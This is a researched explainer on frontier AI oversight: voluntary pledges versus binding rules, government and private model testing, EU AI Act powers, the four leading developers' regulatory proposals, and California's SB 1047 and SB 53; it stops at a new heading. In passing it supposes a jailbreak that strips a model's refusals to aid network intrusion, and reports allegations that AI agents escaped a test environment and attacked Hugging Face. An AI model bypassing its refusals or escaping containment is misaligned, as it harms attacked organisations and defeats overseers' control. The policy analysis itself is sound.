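# AI companies' resistance to third-party oversight and their preference for voluntary commitments

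## What counts as third-party oversight, and when is a commitment binding?

Third-party oversight of artificial intelligence means that someone other than the developer (the company that trains a model) or its customers checks the developer. This can be a regulator, a government institute or an independent auditor. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available at the time and which only a few companies build. Since 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and others have signed public pledges about safety, and several of them let chosen outsiders test models before release. Leading developers, above all OpenAI, Google and Meta, have also often opposed laws that would let outsiders inspect, delay or penalise their work. Their positions differ, and some shifted in 2026, when several company heads called for outside testing and for federal standards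 in the United States.

In this dispute, a "third party" may be an inspector with legal powers or a contractor the developer hired. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. A binding rule is a duty that a public authority or a court can enforce, though many promises fall between the two.

### Five features of any check

Five questions help compare arrangements: who decides whether a check happens, what the checker may see, who learns the result, who can stop or delay a release, and what the consequences of a breach are.

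A few words can change whether a commitment counts as third-party oversight and whether it is binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi company, firmly commit to outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. Other companies use phrases like "as deemed appropriate", which leave the decision to them.

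A test and an audit also differ in what the checker may see. Pre-deployment testing examines a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more broadly, as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. Under the paper's definition, an external audit of a frontier developer also requires deep access to non-public information. A tester can report that a model writes working attack code, while an auditor would also check what the company's own policy prescribes for such a model and whether anyone followed it. The paper grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, with four levels ranging from heavy reliance on what the company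 supplies to being able to rule out deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the upper two levels not yet feasible.

The table gives typical answers for five arrangements. Real ones mix them.

| Arrangement | Who decides on a check | What the checker may see | Who learns the result | Who can stop a release | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The developer | In principle, everything | Management | The developer | Whatever management decides |
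| Invited testing | The developer and the tester, by agreement | What the agreement allows | Both parties; the public if the agreement permits | The developer | Bad publicity, perhaps the end of the agreement |
| Paid external audit | The developer, unless a law or customer demands an audit | Non-public records, systems and staff, within the agreed scope | The board in full, outsiders in summary | The developer | A bad or missing audit opinion |
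| Co-regulation | The industry standard, backed by a public authority | What the standard provides, plus what the authority can demand | The authority, and the public in part | The developer at first, the authority if it steps in | Orders and fines |
| Regulator with a veto | The law | What the regulator needs for its decision | The regulator, and usually the public | The regulator | An unlawful release, with penalties |

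### A flaw ten days before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on the 20th. On the 10th, someone discovers that a short, easily copied instruction makes the model drop its refusals and help a novice break into a company's network. Engineers need about four weeks to make a repair they would trust. A quick filter would block the known wording and some variants. A competitor has announced a launch for the week of the 20th.

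If the company's own staff found the flaw, their report goes to whoever decides the launch date. This is self-regulation, in which companies set and police their own standards. Staff reviewers have the advantage of knowing the model and being able to look at anything, but they often lack a colleague with the authority to overrule the commercial side. In the comparison of safety frameworks, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% on having a board committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. The developer in the example may well delay the launch, but it may also ship with the quick filter, in which case people outside the company might never know about the flaw.

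Now let an invited tester find the flaw. Two government bodies do much of this work:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It sits in the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, and took a new official name in 2026, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government, with more than 100 technical staff and, by the AI Security Institute's own account, access to leading models before their release.

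Private evaluators also test models at developers' invitation. The best known is METR, a non-profit with a few dozen staff, which has also reviewed some of the developers' own risk reports.

In the example, the tester reports the flaw to the developer and waits. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that the new British institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. It still had no regulatory power in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI's position is similar. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and described the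 aim as "voluntary product improvements". Brundage and colleagues note that testing by the two institutes has found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. In the example, though, fixing the flaw would take four weeks and the launch is ten days away, and the developer alone decides whether to delay the launch or go ahead before the flaw is fixed.

Suppose the developer's framework promises not to release a model with a known bypass of this kind. A paid external auditor would record the flaw, the promise and the launch plan, tell the board that the plan breaks company policy, and decline to sign a clean opinion. Directors would then have a document on file that would look very bad in a later lawsuit. But the auditor cannot block the release, and refusing to sign puts pressure on the developer only if someone needs the signature, such as an insurer, a government buyer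 or a large corporate customer.

Under co-regulation, industry drafts or runs the standards and a public authority supervises and enforces them. The nearest example for frontier models is in the European Union, where the AI Act sets binding duties and a voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet them. Signatories are presumed to conform to the Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, they must in return undergo independent outside evaluation, so far as they can find qualified assessors. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models and has had enforcement powers over them since 2 August 2026.

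*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office's powers escalate. The Office can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine. The Office can then require the developer to reduce the risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

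The developer in the example still needs no licence to launch on the 20th. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and ten days is not long for a dialogue. The model would most likely be on the market before any formal order arrived, if one arrived at all. But before launching, the developer would have to consider that it was releasing a model with a documented flaw while under a duty to assess and mitigate serious risks, and that the authority could later ask for the documents.

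When a regulator holds a veto, a launch is blocked by default until the regulator approves it. Aircraft makers, for instance, cannot sell a new design until an aviation authority has certified it. In the example, the launch would not go ahead on the 10th unless the developer persuaded the regulator that the quick filter was enough. The delay would hurt the developer and customers waiting for the model, even if the flaw later proved minor or the regulator was just slow. CAISI and UK AISI have no such power, and the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model but does not approve models in advance.

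### When the company picks and pays the checker

In the invited test and the paid audit, the developer chose the checker. The checker is a third party in the narrow sense that it is a separate organisation. The public probably takes the term to mean somebody who is also free to deliver bad news, and that freedom depends on what the checker stands to lose.

A private assessor that displeases a developer can lose its next contract. Private assessors are generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for work from the companies they examine may drift into "rubber stamping", as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. The bias need not be conscious. Developers also choose whether to be assessed and negotiate the terms, so an assessor that embarrasses one of them may lose access to its next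 model.

Public money removes only part of this dependence. UK AISI has a state budget of £66 million a year, but its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", which either company could presumably end. Government testers can also come under pressure from higher up in government. *AP sources*, an Associated Press report published by PBS News in November 2026, said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

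To make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, insurers could pay them, a regulator could run a common fund, or the whole industry could pay a levy. Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these yet because few people have tested them. They cite one exception, a field experiment with pollution auditors in India by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013). The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had others re-check some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than those the plants hired directly, and the plants they audited cut their emissions. Factory emissions are much easier to measure than AI models, but the finding suggests that who hires the auditor can change what the auditor reports.

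### From promise to law

Suppose the same developer had publicly promised, months earlier, never to release a model with a known bypass of this kind. If it launches on the 20th anyway, the consequences of breaking the promise depend on where the company made it and who can sue.

A company that breaks a promise made only in a pledge signed at a government event faces no direct legal consequence. Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the July 2023 pledges had no enforcement or compliance mechanism. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is also a set of voluntary commitments.

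A public promise can nevertheless become evidence in a deception case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can enforce the ban on deceptive business conduct in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's note on the 2023 pledges, argued that this makes the pledges enforceable. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the legal test is whether a material statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. An unqualified promise that the developer had already decided to ignore might well meet that test. A case based on "We aim to follow best practice" would be much harder to make, and the FTC would have to choose to bring either one.

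States have similar laws, and California has used its own. It sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026, as its Attorney General announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition law and on a public-nuisance provision. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while agents running on those models escaped the test environment and, in July 2026, attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. The state's claim for civil penalties rests partly on safety assurances that no regulator had dictated.

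Contracts and securities law make a promise enforceable for a narrower group. If a bank bought access to the model under a contract that repeats the promise, the bank can claim damages or end the contract, but a hospital that a hacker attacks with the model's help has no rights under that contract. If the company repeated the promise in a filing to investors, US securities law lets the authorities, and in many cases shareholders, sue over a materially false or misleading statement. Shareholders would generally have to show that management knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. The hospital has no claim under securities law either, because that law protects investors.

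A statute can go further and require a company to keep its own commitments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since the start of 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. In the example, if the promise were in the framework, the launch on the 20th would be a violation even without proof that a consumer was misled.

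However, the company writes the rules it must follow. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, says, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." His group accuses OpenAI of failing to publish risk ratings that its own framework calls for; OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. Such a law gives developers some reason to promise less or to promise vaguely. Brundage and colleagues already found that frameworks often set a very high threshold for unacceptable risk and describe safeguards loosely. If the developer in the example had promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations", the quick filter would probably satisfy SB 53.

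EU law has a procedure that starts instead with a risk the authority has already identified. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* of the AI Act says the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting any measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable and far-reaching models, offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition cases, in which companies offer remedies and avoid a formal finding against them. The developer in the example might offer to switch off the model's network tools until the four-week repair is ready. It would choose the wording itself, much as it would under SB 53, but the Commission could refuse an offer that was too weak, and the developer could not quietly drop an offer the Commission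 had accepted.

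## What do OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic say they want?

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a voluntary framework. In June 2026, it asked for a law requiring government testing of the most capable models before release. By 10 August, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had published plans of their own. All four companies now want someone outside the developer to examine a frontier model before its public release. They disagree about what should happen if that outsider objects. They also differ on US state law, which two of the plans don't mention.

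### OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, initially proposed stricter regulation than his company does now. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license work on AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He also wanted an international body. In July 2024 Axios (2024) quoted him recalling his idea of an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and offering ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, as another model. The two are very different, because the IAEA polices civilian nuclear energy and sends inspectors into plants, while ICANN mostly keeps a technical system consistent.

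By March 2025 OpenAI was no longer asking for licences. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, compared the proposals that companies sent to the White House for its "AI Action Plan". OpenAI wanted a narrow, voluntary federal framework that would preempt (override) state AI laws, at a time when more than 700 state bills were under consideration. Companies that joined would get government contracts and early warning of security threats, and the government would get to test their new models. But Meyer pointed out that most of the top developers, including OpenAI, had already promised the Biden administration such tests. The new parts of the offer were mainly benefits to the companies, above all preemption.

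Altman published a blueprint in April 2026 on how the government should limit AI's risks and deal with its economic effects. Much of the reaction was about who wrote it. In *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argues that AI companies "should be the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, counters that governments have so little expertise that rules written without industry might not work at all.

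OpenAI published its detailed plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on 2 June 2026. The company wrote that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments", which is hard to reconcile with its request of the year before. Under the plan, large developers would have to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire an independent auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not "approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

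In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) concludes that "mandatory" here comes close to "advisory". The deadline rule weakens the test most when CAISI is busiest, and Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission. She also objects that Congress could preempt working state laws before the federal system functions, because the blueprint is specific about preemption but depends on tests, definitions and qualified auditors that do not exist yet. OpenAI did write that preemption should come with the comprehensive federal framework "in place", so Khan's objection depends on whether that means enacted or operating.

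OpenAI also disagreed with the White House over who should evaluate risks. It wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do it, while an executive order from the same week put the National Security Agency in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). In OpenAI's mid-July statement, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) encouraged states to copy one another's laws on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. He called this "reverse federalism" because matching state laws would add up to a national standard that Congress could then adopt. He argued that states should keep out of highly technical reviews and national-security risks because federal experts have better access and resources.

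Altman again proposed an international body at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that he asked the leaders for a forum that would set accepted standards for testing, analyse risks impartially and give nations a place to cooperate. Two weeks later, in the Financial Times, he called for the United States to lead the forum. It would serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). A country that stayed out could presumably lose access to American models. Altman named global aviation rules and international financial standards as models alongside the IAEA, so his proposal is broader than the common shorthand, "an IAEA for AI", suggests.

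He left open how the standards would be enforced. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of what happens in the data centres where developers train models. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* advised the G7 leaders to accept the executives' offer, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and that the resulting standards are enforceable.

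### Google

In its March 2025 submission, Google was more open to regulation than OpenAI was. By Meyer's account, Google also wanted a national framework that would override state laws, but it could accept federal regulation of specific uses of AI if developers were not held responsible for other people's misuse of their tools. It opposed laws that would force companies to reveal trade secrets, and it wanted an international norm under which only a company's home government would evaluate its models in depth.

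Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division, DeepMind, went much further on 14 July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

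The AI version would start by choosing a set of benchmarks. Any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were published. Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release, for tests of hacking ability, biological threats, deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers would help design the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

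In the second stage, once the testing protocol had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis wrote that this requirement "could quickly follow", but he gave no date and did not say who would judge whether the protocol was good enough. He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious.

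Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026 and called what he was hearing from the administration "very positive", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

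It is less clear how far Hassabis speaks for Google. He published the essay on his own page, and it does not mention state law, liability for misuse or trade secrets, three issues Google pressed in 2025. Google could support his standards body without changing its position on any of them. His plan is also in some tension with the "home government" norm, because an American body would examine Chinese and European models before they could enter the US market, and other governments might reasonably want to examine Google's in return.

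### Anthropic

Anthropic had asked for disclosure before it asked for a veto. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, explains that in 2023 and 2024 it was still unclear what form the risks would take, so detailed legislation might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and test results, in the hope that later lawmakers could use the evidence to decide what to target. According to Meyer, its March 2025 submission also called for the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, to have a strong role in security testing.

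Amodei says that the evidence now exists. His main example is his own company's model, Claude Mythos Preview, which he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model that exceeds a computing threshold. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes the proposal as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

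The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would require less than news coverage of the plan suggests. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a comparison of the executives' proposals, Amodei's agency can block a release immediately, "from Day 1". The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

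Anthropic, however, lists several options for an agency's power to block models. The agency might fine a developer, forbid it to release further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers might let the agency act only on a short list of violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of a model. They might also require it to go to court first. Anthropic adds that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice later. The agency could therefore block models from the start only if lawmakers chose to give it that power.

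The framework is firmer on how evaluators are chosen and on state laws. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that highly rated evaluators could be assigned at random and paid from a pooled fund, much as in the Indian pollution experiment. It also says Congress should not preempt state laws unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. Even then, preemption should cover only the functions Congress takes over, and compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits.

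### Meta

Meta had not publicised its March 2025 submission when Meyer made his comparison. Its position became much clearer on 10 August 2026, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. His premise differs from that of the other three companies. He worries most about a single company, government or AI system having too much power, and he proposes giving everyone access to powerful AI so that people and institutions keep one another in check.

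Zuckerberg objects to fixed reviews for this reason and because of the race with foreign developers. He argues that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is very valuable, and a policy that delays American releases "even by a month" could give that lead away. Hassabis's review window is almost exactly a month long. Zuckerberg instead proposes that developers send the government intermediate checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in training), along with engineers to help, so that agencies could repair critical systems while training continued. He prefers this "close proactive collaboration" to "a rigid process and review timeline", though he grants that taking more time may be safer when the American lead is longer than a few months.

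Testing checkpoints would give officials earlier warning than testing in the last month before release. But a checkpoint is an unfinished model, and the final product's safeguards may not exist yet. OpenAI wants evaluators to examine the system the public will get, including its safeguards, and reviewing checkpoints cannot replace that.

Meta's independent directors are to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. Zuckerberg writes that no one person, himself included, should decide alone, and he would like to see an industry-wide version of this arrangement. He also acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, which limits how far directors can oppose him.

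Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are central to the essay. Zuckerberg thinks it would be a mistake to restrict them, including foreign ones. Biological weapons are the hardest case for this view. He notes that biological attacks have been rare and says Meta would adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Amodei suspects that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. If he is right, the first harmful example could be very damaging, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

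Meta has a commercial stake in the argument. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company released a new family of open-weight models on the day of the essay, after a year in which it had mixed open and closed releases and fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) includes replies to the essay. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed that open models matter, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked why Meta thought it could control something far more capable.

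### xAI and Microsoft

Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, have not put forward plans as prominent as these four. Microsoft's public contribution in March 2025 was a blog post about export rules for chips. According to Axios, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal in July 2026. Both companies have also accepted outside testing in practice through their May agreements with CAISI.

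### The four plans side by side

The table uses OpenAI's June blueprint, since Altman's international forum has no worked-out rules for single releases.

| | OpenAI | Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI before release; private auditors every year | A standards body that industry funds, with federal agencies and national laboratories | An independent evaluator; later perhaps a government agency | The government, on checkpoints; Meta's board reviews each release |
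| Who can block a release | Only the developer | At first only the developer; later the standards body, for the US market | An agency or a court, depending on the option lawmakers choose | Only the developer |
| When testing becomes mandatory | When CAISI has the capacity | When the protocol has proved itself | Within six months of the law's passage | No mandatory stage |
| State law | Congress overrides state laws on frontier safety | Not addressed | States keep their laws unless federal law is at least as strong | Not addressed |
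| Open-weight models | No separate rule | Same tests as closed models | No separate rule; size thresholds apply | No restrictions |

The measures behind the two "no separate rule" entries would be hard to apply to open-weight models. Khan notes that a developer cannot watch for incidents once others run its model on their own machines, so OpenAI's incident reporting would in practice miss these models. Anthropic's option of restricting a model already in use has the same weakness.

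The plans would lead to different results for the developer in the previous section, which learned ten days before launch that a short instruction made its model help with a break-in. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer could launch on time if it published CAISI's finding and its own reply. It could also launch in the first stage of Hassabis's plan, but in the second the model would fail the test and stay out of the US market until the developer fixed the flaw. Anthropic's agency could step in only if the flaw posed a catastrophic risk, and helping a novice attack one company might not qualify. Under Zuckerberg's proposal, government engineers might have had weeks to protect important networks, but the flaw was in the finished model's refusals, which an early checkpoint may not have had. Meta's directors would then have to decide whether the release still met their criteria.

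### A change of view, or rules that suit the largest companies?

Events in between support the case that the change of view is real. Mythos had shown what a frontier model could do to computer security, and Washington intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Amodei's stated reasons for his shift fit this timing. The plans would also apply first to the companies proposing them, since Hassabis exempts everything below the frontier and Anthropic exempts smaller developers. Some of the executives went further in September, when Amodei called for slower development and Altman and Musk quickly agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted the four biggest developers endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. A real slowdown would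 cost them a lot of money, but merely endorsing one does not.

The less flattering reading is that large companies have chosen rules they can easily meet. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, as Axios observed, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The exemptions for small developers only partly answer this criticism. Khan describes OpenAI's audits and evaluations as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier. She worries even more about who designs the measurements, because a neutral law that relies on industry-shaped benchmarks is in effect an industry regime.

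By mid-2026, the companies also could no longer count on being left alone, because they faced sudden federal orders and a growing set of state laws. In his statement, Lehane openly asks for "a consistent and repeatable approach" to testing. A company could want that for commercial reasons, because it had become frightened of its own models, or both. The companies' motives are probably mixed and different from one another. Anthropic's plan protects state law and rejects legal immunity, so it gives up more of what a large company would normally want than OpenAI's does.

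The companies' actions are better evidence of what they want than their essays, and they could take some steps without waiting for Congress. The first stage of Hassabis's plan needs no statute, so Google could give outside testers every frontier model 30 days before release and publish the dates. OpenAI could publish CAISI's findings on each model with its own replies. Anthropic could let someone else assign its evaluator, and Meta could publish the criteria its directors approve and any releases they reject. It would be stronger evidence if a developer held back a finished model because of an outsider's finding while a competitor was about to launch.

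The Accord of September 2026 does little to settle what the companies want. Leaders of all four signed it, along with Musk and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and it commits them to hire external auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the text says only that it may make sense to turn these voluntary steps into law over time. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for more than that in June, and Meta's Zuckerberg had offered less than an external auditor in August, but companies with either position would have had good reason to sign.

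A company's response to legislation is better evidence of which reading is right, because a bill forces it to choose between parts of its own plan. A developer that mainly wants outside testing should support a bill that requires the tests, even if it leaves state laws in place. One that mainly wants a single, predictable set of rules would probably withdraw its support if the bill no longer overrode state laws, or if it let a regulator choose the auditor.

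## What did the companies do when US states proposed binding rules?

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill that would make developers hire outside evaluators to test their most capable models for catastrophic risk, without waiting for Congress. Anthropic supported it. OpenAI, which had asked for mandatory federal testing in June, opposed it, as did Google, whose AI chief had published his own testing plan in July. The split followed two years of fights over state bills, during which audit requirements were twice dropped before they could take effect.

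### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

California's SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have gone further than any frontier law that states have passed since. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted audit report and let the Attorney General see the full one.

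Under the liability provisions, the Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the model's training cost if a violation of these duties caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

A July 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute lists the companies' objections. OpenAI argued that the safety requirements, including outside evaluations and incident reports, would hinder innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage, and warned that the bill could endanger national security by driving advanced research abroad. Google objected to the burden of testing before release and to state oversight in general, and Meta called the risk assessments too broad. Both wanted rules that fitted federal policy. Formally,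 though, Google registered only as "Oppose Unless Amended" and Meta registered only "Concerns". According to the Longterm Wiki, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, senior Democrats who represent northern California in Congress, also publicly opposed the bill.

Anthropic first asked for changes and got many of them. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Amodei then told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain. Musk, whose company xAI was building the kind of models the bill covered, said it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill.

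These amendments left the annual audit in the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. He asked a group of experts to suggest an alternative.

### SB 53 and what California gave up

Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in 2025 with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. In July he added duties for the largest developers, drawing on the experts' advice to "trust, but verify", according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Developers would choose and publish their own safety practices, and the state would be able to check. The July draft still required an annual outside audit, which would not have begun until 2030.

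Before the legislature voted in September, lawmakers removed the audit requirement, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the tech industry. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for leaving so few people eligible for protection. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on other laws.

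Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Two industry associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. In August OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, a voluntary agreement could have replaced the state's duties. OpenAI eventually supported the bill, but only once it was fairly clear that it would pass, according to Gizmodo. Meta waited until the legislature had voted, then called the bill a step in the right direction. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

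The table shows what changed between the vetoed bill and the later laws. The figures for the three laws come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 1047 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
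| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Largest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
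| Status | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, audits a year later |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but Latham & Watkins call this a "self-described policy commitment" rather than a duty to have an audit. The fines are also small for these companies. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

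### New York drops its audit too

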